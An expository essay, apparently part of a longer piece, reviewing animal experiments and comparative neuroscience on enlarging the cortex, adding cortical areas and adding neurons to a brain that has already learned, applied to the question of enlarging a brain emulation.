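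The cortex begins as a single layer of founder cells around a fluid-filled space. At first each founder divides into two founders, so the layer doubles with every round and spreads sideways. The founders then turn into radial glia, which usually divide into one radial glial cell and one more specialised cell. The specialised cell is often a basal progenitor, which sits further from the fluid and can divide several times before its descendants become neurons. Deep-layer neurons form first and upper-layer neurons last.

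An extra round of division therefore adds far more neurons early than late. A thousand founders become about a million after ten doublings and two million after eleven, enough for a cortex with twice the area. If each of those cells then produces one neuron per round for ten rounds, an eleventh round at that stage adds only 10%. Lancaster reports that in organoids, human founders turn into radial glia later than those of chimpanzees and gorillas, which gives humans a larger starting pool. Extra rounds among the basal progenitors come later still and mostly add upper-layer neurons, so they thicken the cortex more than they widen it.

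### Keeping cells dividing

In 2002 Anjen Chenn and Christopher Walsh were the first to report greatly enlarging an animal's cortex. They gave mice a form of the protein beta-catenin that cells could not break down. Beta-catenin promotes cell division, and the mice's cortex, normally smooth, grew so much that it folded. *Adherens Junctions*, a review, attributes the growth to progenitors that could not stop dividing. According to *Wnt/β‐catenin signaling in brain development and mental disorders*, more of the daughter cells in experiments of this kind went on to divide again, but the cells did not divide any faster.

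Small changes of this sort compound with each round of division. Suppose 100 progenitors go through ten rounds, and each time half of the daughter cells remain progenitors and half become neurons. They produce 1,000 neurons and leave 100 progenitors. If 55% of the daughters remain progenitors instead, they produce about 1,430 neurons and leave about 260 progenitors still dividing.

Chenn and Walsh studied the anatomy of these mice, not their behaviour. A very large increase in cortex is evidently possible, but they reported in 2003 that some neurons had stalled on the way to their layers and that the layers were disorganised.

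### Human genes in other animals

Later researchers mostly used DNA that may have enlarged the cortex in human evolution. The best-studied example is ARHGAP11B, a gene unique to humans that arose as a partial copy of an older one. Marta Florio and colleagues selected it from 56 genes that are active in human radial glia and have no mouse counterpart (*Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion*, 2015). When they expressed it in mouse embryos, basal progenitors multiplied. The cortex folded in about half of the embryos (*Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*).

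Ferrets normally have a folded cortex. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found that the gene ARHGAP11B prolonged the period in which ferrets produce neurons and left them with denser upper layers after birth. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues tested the gene in marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex. Fetuses 50 days before their due date had a larger, folded cortex with more upper-layer neurons, according to Technology Networks' *Human specific gene causes a larger neocortex in monkeys*. The team ended the experiment at that stage on ethical grounds, because it expected the gene to change how the cortex developed, so nobody knows how such a marmoset would have thought.

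Lancaster gives two reasons to doubt that ARHGAP11B made the human brain large. The gene adds upper-layer neurons, yet the upper layers make up no more of the cortex in humans than in other apes. And several of the 76,215 healthy people in a genome database have no working copy of the gene.

The NOTCH2NL genes seem more important, since nobody in the same database lacks both copies of one of them, NOTCH2NLA. Extra NOTCH2NL in the mouse cortex increases the number of progenitors. In human organoids, removing two of the genes makes progenitors turn into neurons too early. These experiments cover only development. The closest evidence on behaviour comes from people with 1q21.1 duplications, but their outcomes are mixed, and they carry extra copies of these genes and several others.

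HARE5 is an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that controls how active a nearby gene is. In 2015 researchers gave some mice the human version and others the chimpanzee version, and the human version produced a larger cortex. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that the added DNA was inserted at different places in the genome, which could also have affected its activity. Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, used genome editing to put the human version into mice. The cortex was again larger, with more excitatory neurons. Press accounts reported an increase in brain size of about 6.5%.

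Liu and colleagues also recorded brain activity in the living mice and found that cortical regions worked more independently. That could mean each region had become more specialised, which might help the animal, or that the regions were sharing less information, as Hofman would predict for a larger cortex. An increase of 6.5% seems too small for wiring limits to matter much, so specialisation is perhaps the better guess. Tests of learning and memory could help decide between the two explanations.

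### Larger cortex, better memory

*Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion*, by Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues, reports that ARHGAP11B mice kept their extra cortex and neurons into adulthood. MPI-CBG, the researchers' institute, describes a test of the mice in *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter* (2021). A group of mice lived in a cage with water bottles at the corners. After a while only one corner gave water, and the researchers changed which one every day, so the mice had to learn the pattern. The ARHGAP11B mice made fewer mistakes than ordinary mice.

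The team ran four tests of learning and memory, but this is the only one in which the institute describes an advantage. The ARHGAP11B mice were also less anxious and stayed longer in the brightly lit centre of an open arena. A calmer mouse might search a changed cage more effectively without being any cleverer. The gene might also improve flexibility in some way other than by enlarging the cortex. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, published in August 2025, links a different enhancer to cognitive flexibility in an experiment that was not about enlarging the cortex.

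A second gene, SERPINA3, had broader effects. Humans and mice both have a version of it, but the mouse version is inactive in the developing brain. In *Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice* (2022), Zhao, Feng and colleagues switched on the human version in the progenitors of mouse embryos. As adults, the mice had a longer and thicker cortex, with more upper-layer neurons and no loss of deep ones. They explored new arms of a maze more, preferred new objects to familiar ones, and more quickly learned the position of a platform hidden in a pool of water. In an eight-arm maze, they were better at telling two arms apart when one other arm lay between them, but the advantage was not statistically significant when three did.

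These mice were no calmer than ordinary mice, so lower anxiety can't explain their scores. However, each group had only 8 to 16 mice, and the gene was probably more active than it would be in a person. It was also switched on in progenitors outside the cortex. Zhao and colleagues found that new cells were not dividing faster in the adult hippocampus, but that doesn't rule out a difference there that arose before birth. These results suggest that a mouse born with a somewhat larger cortex can remember at least as well as other mice, and probably better.

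### Too many upper-layer neurons

In 2014 Wei-Qun Fang and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. They injected the drug XAV939 into the brains of mouse embryos about two thirds of the way through pregnancy, when the progenitors of upper-layer neurons were multiplying. The drug stops cells from breaking down the protein Axin, and it briefly increased the number of these progenitors. The mice grew up with too many excitatory neurons in the upper layers. They groomed themselves excessively and behaved abnormally towards other mice, which the researchers compared to autism.

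This matters for the disordered-cognition prediction because the mice had no mutation. People with PTEN mutations have altered neurons all their lives, whereas these mice were exposed to a drug once, briefly, before birth. If the surplus itself caused the mice's problems, operators could cause similar problems by adding healthy neurons. But the drug may have changed the cells as well as multiplying them. Ofer Yizhar, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Surplus of neurons spurs autism traits in mice*, wanted to see whether blocking the same pathway would rescue the animals. Dan Feldman, another neuroscientist quoted there, said more work was needed to find out what was wrong with their circuits.

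In *Developmental overproduction of cortical superficial neurons impairs adult auditory cortical processing*, Merkler, Ip and Sakata (2025) trained 16 mice that had extra cortical neurons after exposure to XAV939, and 11 others, to lick a spout when they heard a burst of noise. Both groups learned the task equally quickly, but the exposed mice detected the noise less reliably and reacted more slowly. Their thalamus responded normally to sound, but excitatory neurons in their auditory cortex fired less, both in silence and in response to noise, and had fewer effective connections with one another. The impairment therefore seems to arise in the cortex, where the extra neurons were.

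The study has some weaknesses. The experimenters knew which mice had received the drug, and all the mice in the hearing tests were male. In adults, the thickening of the upper layers fell just short of statistical significance. But a second group of mice showed the same poor hearing.

Surprisingly, earlier work with the same drug had found that the mice saw better than normal. Merkler and colleagues suggest that extra neurons may help an animal tell things apart without helping it notice them. Suppose each picture activates 10 neurons out of 100. Two unrelated pictures then share one active neuron on average. With 200 neurons and still 10 active, the average overlap falls to half a neuron, so the pictures are easier to distinguish. Noticing a faint sound depends more on how strongly the cortex responds overall, and in these mice it responded weakly. An operator who added neurons to an emulation's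 existing areas might get the same mix of gains and losses.

| Change | Animal | Effect on the cortex | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-catenin that cells can't break down | Mouse | Very large, folded, with disorganised layers | Not tested |
| ARHGAP11B | Ferret | Denser upper layers | Not tested |
| ARHGAP11B | Marmoset fetus | Larger and folded | Not tested; study ended before birth |
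| ARHGAP11B | Adult mouse | Larger, with more neurons | More flexible memory, less anxiety |
| SERPINA3 | Adult mouse | Longer and thicker, with more upper-layer neurons | Better on several memory tests |
| NOTCH2NL | Mouse embryo | More progenitors | Not tested |
| Human HARE5 | Mouse | Slightly larger, with more excitatory neurons | Regions more independent; learning not tested |
| XAV939 | Adult mouse | More upper-layer neurons | Autism-like behaviour, poorer hearing, better vision |

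### Why the results differ

An imbalance between the layers can't be the whole explanation, though it is the most obvious one. SERPINA3 also added upper-layer neurons without changing the deep layers, and those mice did well. ARHGAP11B has a similar effect on the layers in ferrets and marmosets.

The balance between excitation and inhibition is a better candidate. Most of the cortex's inhibitory neurons form elsewhere in the brain and migrate in, so a treatment that multiplies cortical progenitors adds mainly excitatory neurons, as XAV939 did. Merkler and colleagues describe earlier measurements in which the upper layers of exposed mice had too many excitatory synapses relative to inhibitory ones at 18 days old and too few at 60 days. The young brain seems to have overcompensated for the surplus, which would explain why the adult cortex was too quiet. Zhao and colleagues don't know how the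 circuits changed in their SERPINA3 mice, so we can't yet say whether those mice avoided this imbalance.

If this explanation is right, operators should add inhibitory neurons along with excitatory ones. They should also keep testing for a long time, because an emulation with working plasticity might be overexcited soon after an enlargement and underactive months later.

The amount of growth probably matters too. The beta-catenin mice had the most extra cortex and disorganised layers, while the mice that did well on memory tests had modest increases. *TSC tunes progenitor balance and upper layer neuron generation* fits this pattern. It links the TSC proteins, which restrain the MTOR growth pathway, to both the production of upper-layer neurons and abnormal cortical connections. It also suggests that humans gained upper-layer neurons in evolution because their TSC levels fell. Perhaps a small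 reduction in TSC is useful but a large one is harmful. In the XAV939 experiments, however, mice given more of the drug had neither thicker upper layers nor worse hearing than mice given less, so these experiments provide little evidence about dose.

Timing affects which cells multiply. Stable beta-catenin enlarges the cortex by keeping radial glia dividing, and human HARE5 strengthens the same signalling pathway. The drug XAV939 weakens that pathway but also produces extra neurons, because it acts later and on a different kind of progenitor. A gene like ARHGAP11B raises neuron production over much of development, while XAV939 causes one sudden surplus. A gradual increase might give the rest of the brain more time to adapt, but nobody has directly compared gradual and sudden increases.

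Some of the contrast may also come from the choice of tests. Xing and colleagues were interested in human intelligence and tested memory, while Fang and colleagues were interested in autism and looked at grooming and social behaviour. ARHGAP11B mice might interact poorly with other mice, and XAV939 mice might be good at finding a water bottle that moves every day. Giving both kinds of mice all the tests would be a simple and valuable experiment.

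### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding can enlarge the brain without anyone having to choose a gene or a drug. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies, small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations the brains of the two groups differed in size by about 9%. Large-brained females were better at using the number of symbols on a card to find food. But the large-brained fish, especially the males, had smaller guts, and large-brained fish produced 19% fewer offspring.

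Bostrom and Sandberg argue that evolution may have kept brains small for reasons that no longer apply. The guppies' smaller guts and fewer offspring are reasons of this kind, since an emulation has neither a gut nor offspring. The guppies also had genetic variation built up over many generations, so selection could favour combinations of genes that built a larger brain with its parts in proportion. That may be why the larger brains caused no obvious disorder.

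Kotrschal and colleagues compared large-brained fish with small-brained ones, so the difference they found could mean that shrinking a brain does harm, not that enlarging it helps. Fish also have no layered cortex, so the result is about whole brains.

### From a mouse to an emulation

By Mahon's figures, a mouse's brain weighs about half a gram and a human's about 2,700 times as much. Doubling a mouse's cortex would lengthen the distances inside it by only two or three millimetres, so these experiments can hardly test whether slow signals or sparse wiring would impair a larger human brain. Adding cortex might keep helping a mouse well past the point where it stopped helping a human, or the reverse.

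None of the animals whose behaviour researchers tested had close to twice the normal amount of cortex, so the successful experiments are compatible with both steady gains and diminishing returns. They are evidence against a strong version of the disordered-cognition prediction, in which any surplus does harm. The XAV939 mice are evidence against the opposite view, that healthy extra neurons are always harmless.

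The tests were also simple. Remembering where a platform or a water bottle is takes spatial memory and some flexibility, but a person's reasoning depends on language and long chains of inference, which mice can't show. If enlarging the cortex slightly impaired such reasoning, experiments on mice would not reveal it.

Finally, in the altered mammals, extra neurons could compete for connections and surplus cells could die before the animal had learned anything it could lose. An emulation that models only the adult brain would lack the developmental processes that helped these animals adjust.

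## Enlarging existing cortical areas or adding new ones

The altered mice, ferrets and marmosets gained neurons, but no one has reported that they gained new cortical areas. Human evolution both enlarged existing areas and added new ones. Whether larger areas or new ones would suit an emulation better depends partly on how a patch of cortex comes to handle sight, touch or planning.

### How a patch of cortex becomes an area

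In an early embryo, the cortex is much the same tissue from front to back. Groups of cells at its edges release signalling proteins, which spread through the tissue and become more dilute with distance. One of them, FGF8, comes from the front edge. Its concentration affects which genes are active in a cell, and those genes affect what kind of area the cell's descendants form. For example, if the concentration halved with every millimetre and a gene were active only above a quarter of the starting level, that gene would be active only in the front two millimetres. Several overlapping gradients can lay out a rough map of the areas in this way before any signals arrive from the eyes or ears.

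Axons from the thalamus grow into the cortex, and their activity then helps to refine the map by shaping the areas they reach. In mice, each large whisker has its own cluster of neurons, called a barrel, in the touch area. If researchers destroy a whisker's follicle soon after birth, that whisker's barrel doesn't form.

Genes can resize a whole group of areas together. *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling between related cortical primary and higher order sensory areas* describes mice with too much or too little Emx2 activity. This gene is most active towards the back of the cortex, where the visual areas form. The size of the primary visual area varied over a range equal to about 80% of its normal size. The higher visual areas grew or shrank in proportion, with normal cell structure and connections. An operator who enlarged only the primary visual area would therefore create a mismatch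 not seen in these mice.

A larger area doesn't always work better. In 2007 Axel Leingärtner and colleagues used Emx2 to change the size of the areas for touch and movement. Mice with smaller areas did worse on tests of touch and coordination, but mice with larger ones could do worse too. The researchers suggested that an area's best size depends on the rest of the system it belongs to. Changing Emx2 moves the borders between areas, so one area grows as its neighbours shrink, whereas operators of an emulation could enlarge an area without shrinking any other.

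### More areas, but mostly larger ones

In 2005 Mark Changizi and Shinsuke Shimojo collected published maps of the cortex and found that the number of areas grows roughly as the cube root of grey matter volume, so a cortex with eight times the volume would have about twice as many areas. They also reported that the number of areas grows as the square root of the number of neurons, but that assumes neurons become sparser as the cortex grows, which they hardly do in primates.

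The cube-root rule works fairly well across mammals. Mahon puts the number of areas at 10 to 15 in small-brained mammals and near 200 in humans, a 13- to 20-fold rise. The human cortex weighs about 12,000 times as much as a smoky shrew's, so the rule predicts a 23-fold rise. The rule does worse within primates. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) compares a macaque map of 129 areas with a human map of 180 per hemisphere. Humans have 15 times as much grey matter as macaques, so the rule predicts about 320. But different teams drew the two maps using different methods, so the shortfall may not be real.

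A doubled human cortex would have about 47 new areas in each hemisphere if it followed the cube-root rule, or about 16 if it followed the trend from macaques to humans. Either way, the average area would grow by at least 59%, so most of the new cortex would go into existing areas.

One of several ideas about where new areas come from is that existing areas split. Ferrante, Wei and Koulakov (2014), in *Statistical model of evolution of brain parcellation*, modelled evolution as a series of such splits, in which an area's chance of splitting depends only on its size. After several splits, an area's size is the original size multiplied by a string of fractions, such as 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5. Such products tend towards a lognormal distribution, with many small areas and a few very large ones. Real area sizes in mice, macaques and humans come close to this pattern, but other processes can also produce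 it.

An older version of the splitting idea held that new areas appear mainly when parts of an old one lose different connections. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* describes this theory as largely discredited because it overemphasized lost connections. The neuroscientist Leah Krubitzer has proposed instead that an area can start to divide when a new kind of input enters it. The new inputs first form scattered patches among the old ones, and over many generations the patches may gather into a separate area.

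A larger cortex doesn't necessarily have more areas. *Cortical plasticity within and across lifetimes* compares the guinea pig with its relative the capybara, which can weigh 130 times as much. The capybara's cortex is much larger, but its primary sensory areas take up similar proportions of it. The California ground squirrel is about as heavy as a guinea pig, yet it has more cortical areas than a capybara. On Krubitzer's account, an operator would have to supply a new mix of inputs as well as new tissue to create a new area.

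### The tethering hypothesis

Association cortex grew much more than sensory cortex in human evolution. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, measured brain scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. The primary visual area takes up about 11% of grey matter in macaques, 6% in chimpanzees and 3% in humans. This area is about four times as large in humans as in macaques, while the whole cortex is 15 times as large. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* reports that two left frontal areas involved in language are six to seven times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while grey matter as a whole is about four times as large.

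Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen offered an explanation in *The evolution of distributed association networks in the human brain* (2013). Chemical gradients and early sensory activity strongly influence, or "tether", cortex near the primary areas. When the cortical sheet expanded rapidly, large parts of it may have ended up beyond the reach of those influences. For example, if signals from each end of a 10 mm sheet fix the identity of the nearest 2 mm, 6 mm remains in between. If the sheet doubles in length and the signals reach no further, the middle grows to 16 mm.

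Sensory areas form hierarchies, in which each area passes its results to the next. Buckner and Krienen think the untethered cortex instead formed networks with dense links between widely separated regions. Buckner explains in Humphries (2014), *Harvard's Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen say areas of the brain were untethered*, that the regions in the gaps begin to connect with one another as the brain grows. On this view, some of the cortex that people use for planning and language began as a by-product of growth.

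If the hypothesis is right, a larger brain grown from a simulated infancy might gain useful association cortex without anyone designing it, which would favour steady gains. But *Mapping multiple principles of parietal–frontal cortical organization using functional connectivity* notes that the hypothesis has not yet been verified. Distance from the signals also can't fully explain which regions expanded. The prefrontal cortex is one of the regions that expanded most, yet it forms close to the front edge of the embryonic cortex, where FGF8 comes from.

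### Is the human prefrontal cortex unusually large?

The prefrontal cortex seems the obvious area to enlarge because of its role in planning and executive function. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that each cortical area has its own scaling exponent, and that the prefrontal exponent is high. The prefrontal share of the cortex should therefore rise in any primate whose cortex grows. Researchers have long disagreed about whether evolution singled out the human prefrontal cortex by making it even larger than this trend predicts.

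Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, argue that the prefrontal cortex of great apes and humans is larger, relative to the primary visual area and the frontal motor areas, than the trend for other primates predicts. Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, analysed five sets of data and found that human frontal regions are as large as expected from the size of other brain structures. The choice of comparison region probably explains part of the disagreement. The visual area grew slowly, so almost any association area will look large beside it. When Smaers and colleagues compared the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex instead, the excess of grey matter was clear in one set of data (p = 0.007) but fell just short of significance in the other (p = 0.061).

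The result also depends on whether researchers measure volume or count neurons. In *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution* (2016), Mariana Gabi and colleagues found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. They counted neurons in one brain per species and defined the region as everything in front of the corpus callosum, a convenient boundary that excludes part of the prefrontal cortex.

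| Prefrontal share | Macaque | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter, defined by cell structure (Donahue and colleagues) | 13% | 17% | 21% |
| Grey matter in front of the corpus callosum (Donahue and colleagues) | 10% | 14% | 15% |
| White matter in front of the corpus callosum (Donahue and colleagues) | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Neurons in front of the corpus callosum (Gabi and colleagues) | 7.35% | – | 8% |

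Donahue and colleagues object that this boundary underestimates the prefrontal cortex, especially in humans. But by their stricter definition, the boundary misses about a quarter of the region in both humans and macaques, so the undercount can't explain why the region's share of volume rises while its share of neurons barely does. A likelier reason is that human prefrontal neurons are less densely packed and have more elaborate dendrites. Prefrontal cortex seems to have gained connections faster than cells, so adding neurons alone would not reproduce how it evolved.

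### A second whisker map and a seeing auditory cortex

Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove came close to adding an area in 2001. They used electrical pulses to insert the FGF8 gene into cells of the cortex in mouse embryos. Strengthening the normal source of FGF8 at the front of the cortex moved the borders between areas backwards, and blocking some of the protein moved them forwards. In some embryos they created an additional source near the back, and some of these mice grew part of a second set of whisker barrels, a mirror image of the first.

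A single misplaced signal can therefore make the cortex form a second copy of a complicated map, including a place for the thalamus to connect. But the copy was incomplete, and it formed in cortex that would otherwise have become something else. The researchers studied the animals' anatomy and didn't test their sense of touch, so nobody knows whether the second map improved it.

Mriganka Sur and colleagues changed the inputs to the cortex instead. Ferrets are born with such immature brains that surgeons can still redirect the axons from their eyes. The team removed the normal inputs to the part of the thalamus that handles sound, and axons from the eyes grew into it, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. The auditory cortex developed a map of the visual field, and many of its neurons responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

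In 2000 the team tested ferrets that had had this operation on one side of the brain. The ferrets learned to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, which was at first shown only to the normal hemisphere. When the light was later shown only to the rewired hemisphere, they mostly went to the spout for light. They seem to have experienced it as something seen, though less sharply than normal.

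This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give new cortex a function by choosing its inputs. But the rewired tissue already had normal layers and established outputs, and the visual map that formed in it was less orderly than usual. The ferrets were also newborn and had their whole lives to learn.

### What has to grow with the cortex

In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the sizes of brain parts in 131 species of mammal. The size of the whole brain predicted the size of most parts very well, the main exception being the system for smell, and a single factor accounted for about 96% of the variation. They proposed that the parts scale together because they share a developmental schedule. When the schedule stretches, structures whose cells keep dividing for longer grow most. If it were 20% longer, a structure that normally goes through 10 doublings would get two more and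 become four times as large, while one with 20 doublings would get four more and become 16 times as large. The cortex forms late, so it would take up a growing share of larger brains even if selection never favoured it specifically.

That 96% leaves more room for independent variation than it appears to, because brain parts vary enormously in size between species. If one SD is a factor of ten, the remaining 4% of the variance still corresponds to an SD of a factor of about 1.6. DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, report that recent studies largely reject developmental constraints as a major influence on brain structure. Nocturnal primates, for example, evolved more brain tissue for smell, and daytime primates more for vision. Modern humans have larger cerebellar regions than Neanderthals, although their brains were about the same size. In this view, parts often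 evolve together because their functions are linked.

Operators of an emulation could leave the thalamus and cerebellum alone if these grew only because development tied them to the cortex. But if a larger cortex needs them to be larger too, adding cortex alone could waste the addition or disturb the existing cortex.

A partner region need not grow at the same rate as the cortical area it connects to. *An evolutionary scaling law for the primate visual system* (Stevens, 2001) found that the number of neurons in the primary visual area grows as the 3/2 power of the number in the visual thalamus. Doubling the number of neurons in the visual area would therefore go with about 59% more thalamic neurons. Stevens proposes that the thalamus supplies a two-dimensional picture and the cortex adds a third dimension, the angle of the edge at each point. A picture of 100 × 100 points needs 10,000 inputs,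 but with 100 possible angles at each point the cortex needs a million neurons. An emulation with ordinary eyes has no finer picture to send, so extra thalamic neurons might do little.

The cerebellum has grown at least as fast as the cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that from the smoky shrew to humans, the number of neurons rose 1,633-fold in the cortex, 3,285-fold in the cerebellum and only 115-fold in the rest of the brain. If a doubled human cortex continued that trend, the cerebellum would need about 78 billion more neurons and the rest of the brain about 0.4 billion. A trend based on two such different species is only a rough guide, and the elephant shows that the cerebellum can grow independently of the cortex. Smaers and colleagues note that the parts of the cerebellum connected to the prefrontal cortex expanded along with it in apes and humans, so the cerebellum may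 need to grow only in the parts that form loops with the new cortex.

### Three options for an emulation

**A larger prefrontal area** is the most conservative option. Doubling the region that Gabi and colleagues measured would take about 1.3 billion neurons, only 8% of the cortex. The new neurons could receive inputs from the same parts of the thalamus and association cortex as their neighbours, and send outputs to the same targets. Primate evolution is a good precedent. The nearest parallel in people, the group of autistic boys with 67% more prefrontal neurons, is less reassuring. Genetic estimates for single regions are too uncertain to show which is best to enlarge.

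An enlarged area could also gain too much influence. Smaers and colleagues describe how such areas can send axons to targets they did not previously reach and displace other connections. In an emulation, new connections need not displace old ones, but their signals could still overwhelm the older ones.

**A duplicated area** would copy an existing one, including its neurons, synapses and learned settings. If both copies kept the original inputs and sent outputs at half strength, the rest of the brain would at first receive almost the same signals as before. But two exact copies with the same inputs and learning rule would keep changing identically, so the second would add nothing. Operators would have to give the copies partly different inputs, or introduce small random differences between them, and then let them specialise.

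The second whisker map is a partial precedent. *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity* describes another possible one, in which several large networks in the human cortex each consist of distant regions arranged in a similar pattern. Evolution may have reused one wiring plan, though the resemblance doesn't prove that any network began as a copy of another.

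**A blank area** would have normal layers and cell types but no learned connections, and operators would have to choose its inputs and outputs. The output connections could start near zero strength and strengthen only as the area learned something useful. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex responds during Braille reading and some language tasks, so cortex can take on functions very different from its usual ones. But that cortex, like the rewired ferrets', took on its new role early in life.

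| Option | Inputs and outputs | Training | Natural precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger prefrontal area | Shared with neighbouring neurons | Existing skills give it a start | Good, from primate evolution |
| Duplicated area | Copied, then partly changed | Must make the copies specialise | Partial, from the second whisker map |
| Blank area | Chosen by the operators | Longest, with almost nothing to build on | Weak for adults |

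Training a blank association area could take a very long time. Smaers and colleagues report that genes involved in building synapses reach peak activity in the human prefrontal cortex about five years after birth, compared with a few months in chimpanzees and macaques. Human axons continue to gain insulation into a person's twenties. An emulation running at 100 times natural speed could fit 20 years of experience into about ten weeks, but the person would still live through all 20 years. A larger brain grown from a simulated infancy would avoid much of this wait, because all its areas would mature during the same childhood.

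## Adding neurons to a brain that has already learned

An adult emulation's memories, skills and habits are stored in the strengths of the connections between its neurons, and any new neurons would join that network. Those strengths allow part of a pattern of activity, such as the part evoked by the smell of a kitchen, to bring back the rest. Many memories share the same neurons, so a small change to a circuit can affect a lot of memories.

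Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs total at least 100, and learning has set its synapses so that a familiar face produces 110 and a stranger's face 90. If new neurons always add 15, the neuron will fire for both faces, but raising its threshold to 115 fixes this. If they add an amount that varies between 0 and 40 from moment to moment, the familiar face produces 110 to 150 and the stranger's 90 to 130, and no threshold reliably separates them. Untrained new neurons are likely to send signals that vary like this.

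Learning can then make the damage last. Each time the neuron wrongly fires for a stranger, its plasticity may strengthen the synapses that carried signals about the stranger's face, and removing the new neurons would not undo that strengthening.

### Forgetting in mice

A few parts of the adult mammalian brain produce new neurons, a process called adult neurogenesis. In mice, one of these parts is the dentate gyrus, in the hippocampus. A young neuron there grows an axon into the next part of the hippocampus and contacts 11 to 15 cells. Its connections may sit beside older ones or replace them.

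In *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy* (2014), Akers, Martinez-Canabal and colleagues tested whether new neurons disturb existing memories. They gave mice electric shocks in an unfamiliar box, put them back in it later and measured how much they froze in fear. Adult mice froze as much after 28 days as after one. Infant mice, which produce many more new neurons, froze after one day but much less after a week.

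The researchers then changed the rate of neurogenesis after the mice had learned. Adults with a running wheel produced more new neurons than sedentary mice and remembered the box less well six weeks later. Running affects the brain in other ways too, so the team repeated the experiment with mice whose newly dividing cells could be killed with a drug. In these mice, running neither increased neurogenesis nor caused forgetting. In infant mice, slowing neurogenesis reduced forgetting.

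Guinea pigs and degus (another rodent) form most of their dentate neurons before birth, and their infants remembered for about a month. When researchers raised neurogenesis in these infants, the infants forgot. *Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of multiple types of memory in the rat* (Scott, Terstege and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to rats and other tasks.

The effect has limits. Mice that received more shocks during training forgot less. Running did not weaken the memory of a taste that had made the mice ill, a kind of memory that doesn't depend on the hippocampus. And in two groups of infant mice, the rate of cell division statistically explained only about 21% and 10% of the differences in how well individual mice remembered.

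The forgetting seems to depend more on new connections than on new cells. According to the review *Engram neurons*, forgetting does not happen if researchers stop the new neurons from growing synapses, and it increases if they make the neurons grow more synapses without adding cells. This is encouraging for emulation because operators would control the connections directly, and a new neuron that receives signals but sends none can't disturb the rest of the network.

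Some forgotten memories may also be recoverable. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* describes experiments in which researchers labelled the neurons active during an infant animal's experience. Activating the same neurons in adulthood brought the lost memory back, and in a later study the animals could then recall it without further artificial activation. Operators could try reactivating patterns of activity saved before the enlargement.

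*Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons* reports that extra neurogenesis in the hippocampus spares older memories. Many neuroscientists think that memories come to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the cortex as they age. If that is why the older memories survive, the finding is less reassuring about adding neurons to the cortex, where those memories are partly stored.

### Telling similar things apart

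New neurons can also help. In *Increasing adult hippocampal neurogenesis is sufficient to improve pattern separation* (2011), Sahay, Scobie and colleagues deleted a gene that normally makes most young dentate neurons die, which gave adult mice about 1.8 times as many young neurons. They then shocked these mice and a control group in one box but not in a similar one. At first both groups feared both boxes, but the mice with extra neurons learned to tell the boxes apart four days sooner.

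The mice with extra neurons did no better than ordinary mice at recognising objects, finding a hidden platform or distinguishing two very different boxes. Sahay and colleagues also found no sign that the extra neurons erased earlier memories, which seems to conflict with the work on forgetting. The difference may be due to how strong the original memories were or how each team increased neurogenesis. Other results are also inconsistent. *Ablating Adult Neurogenesis in the Rat Has No Effect on Spatial Processing* reports that rats without new neurons navigated normally.

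*Adult neurogenesis reconciles flexibility and stability of olfactory perceptual memory* models the smell system and suggests how new neurons could protect memories. In the model, young neurons change easily and become less plastic with age. As a result, memories that would otherwise fade within a week stay stable for more than a month, and only a vast increase in the supply of new neurons makes them fade much sooner. An emulation's operators could make added neurons less plastic with age in the same way, but doubling the cortex would be a vast increase, so memories might still fade sooner.

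Researchers still disagree about whether adult humans make new neurons. In 2018 Shawn Sorrells and colleagues found almost no young neurons in the adult human dentate gyrus, while Maura Boldrini and colleagues found thousands, even in people in their seventies. In 2025 another team reported dividing precursor cells in adults, though not in every brain. The question is hard to settle partly because the usual marker for young neurons also labels older ones that never matured, as Pattaro, Ghibaudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*.

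Those dormant neurons may be a better precedent for enlarging a human cortex. They form before birth, stay immature for years and can later become working cortical neurons. Large-brained mammals have less adult neurogenesis than mice but many more dormant neurons, spread through the second layer across the cortex. Experiments in mice show that dormant neurons can join adult circuits, so an adult cortex can apparently incorporate some additional neurons without obvious harm, though nobody knows what they contribute.

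### Songbirds

Some songbirds add and lose neurons on a much larger scale. A brain area called HVC controls learned song. In white-crowned sparrows, it gains tens of thousands of neurons by spring and loses many after the breeding season. The sparrow's song becomes less consistent outside that season, but the bird returns to the same song each year. Canaries also replace HVC neurons, and they change their songs each year.

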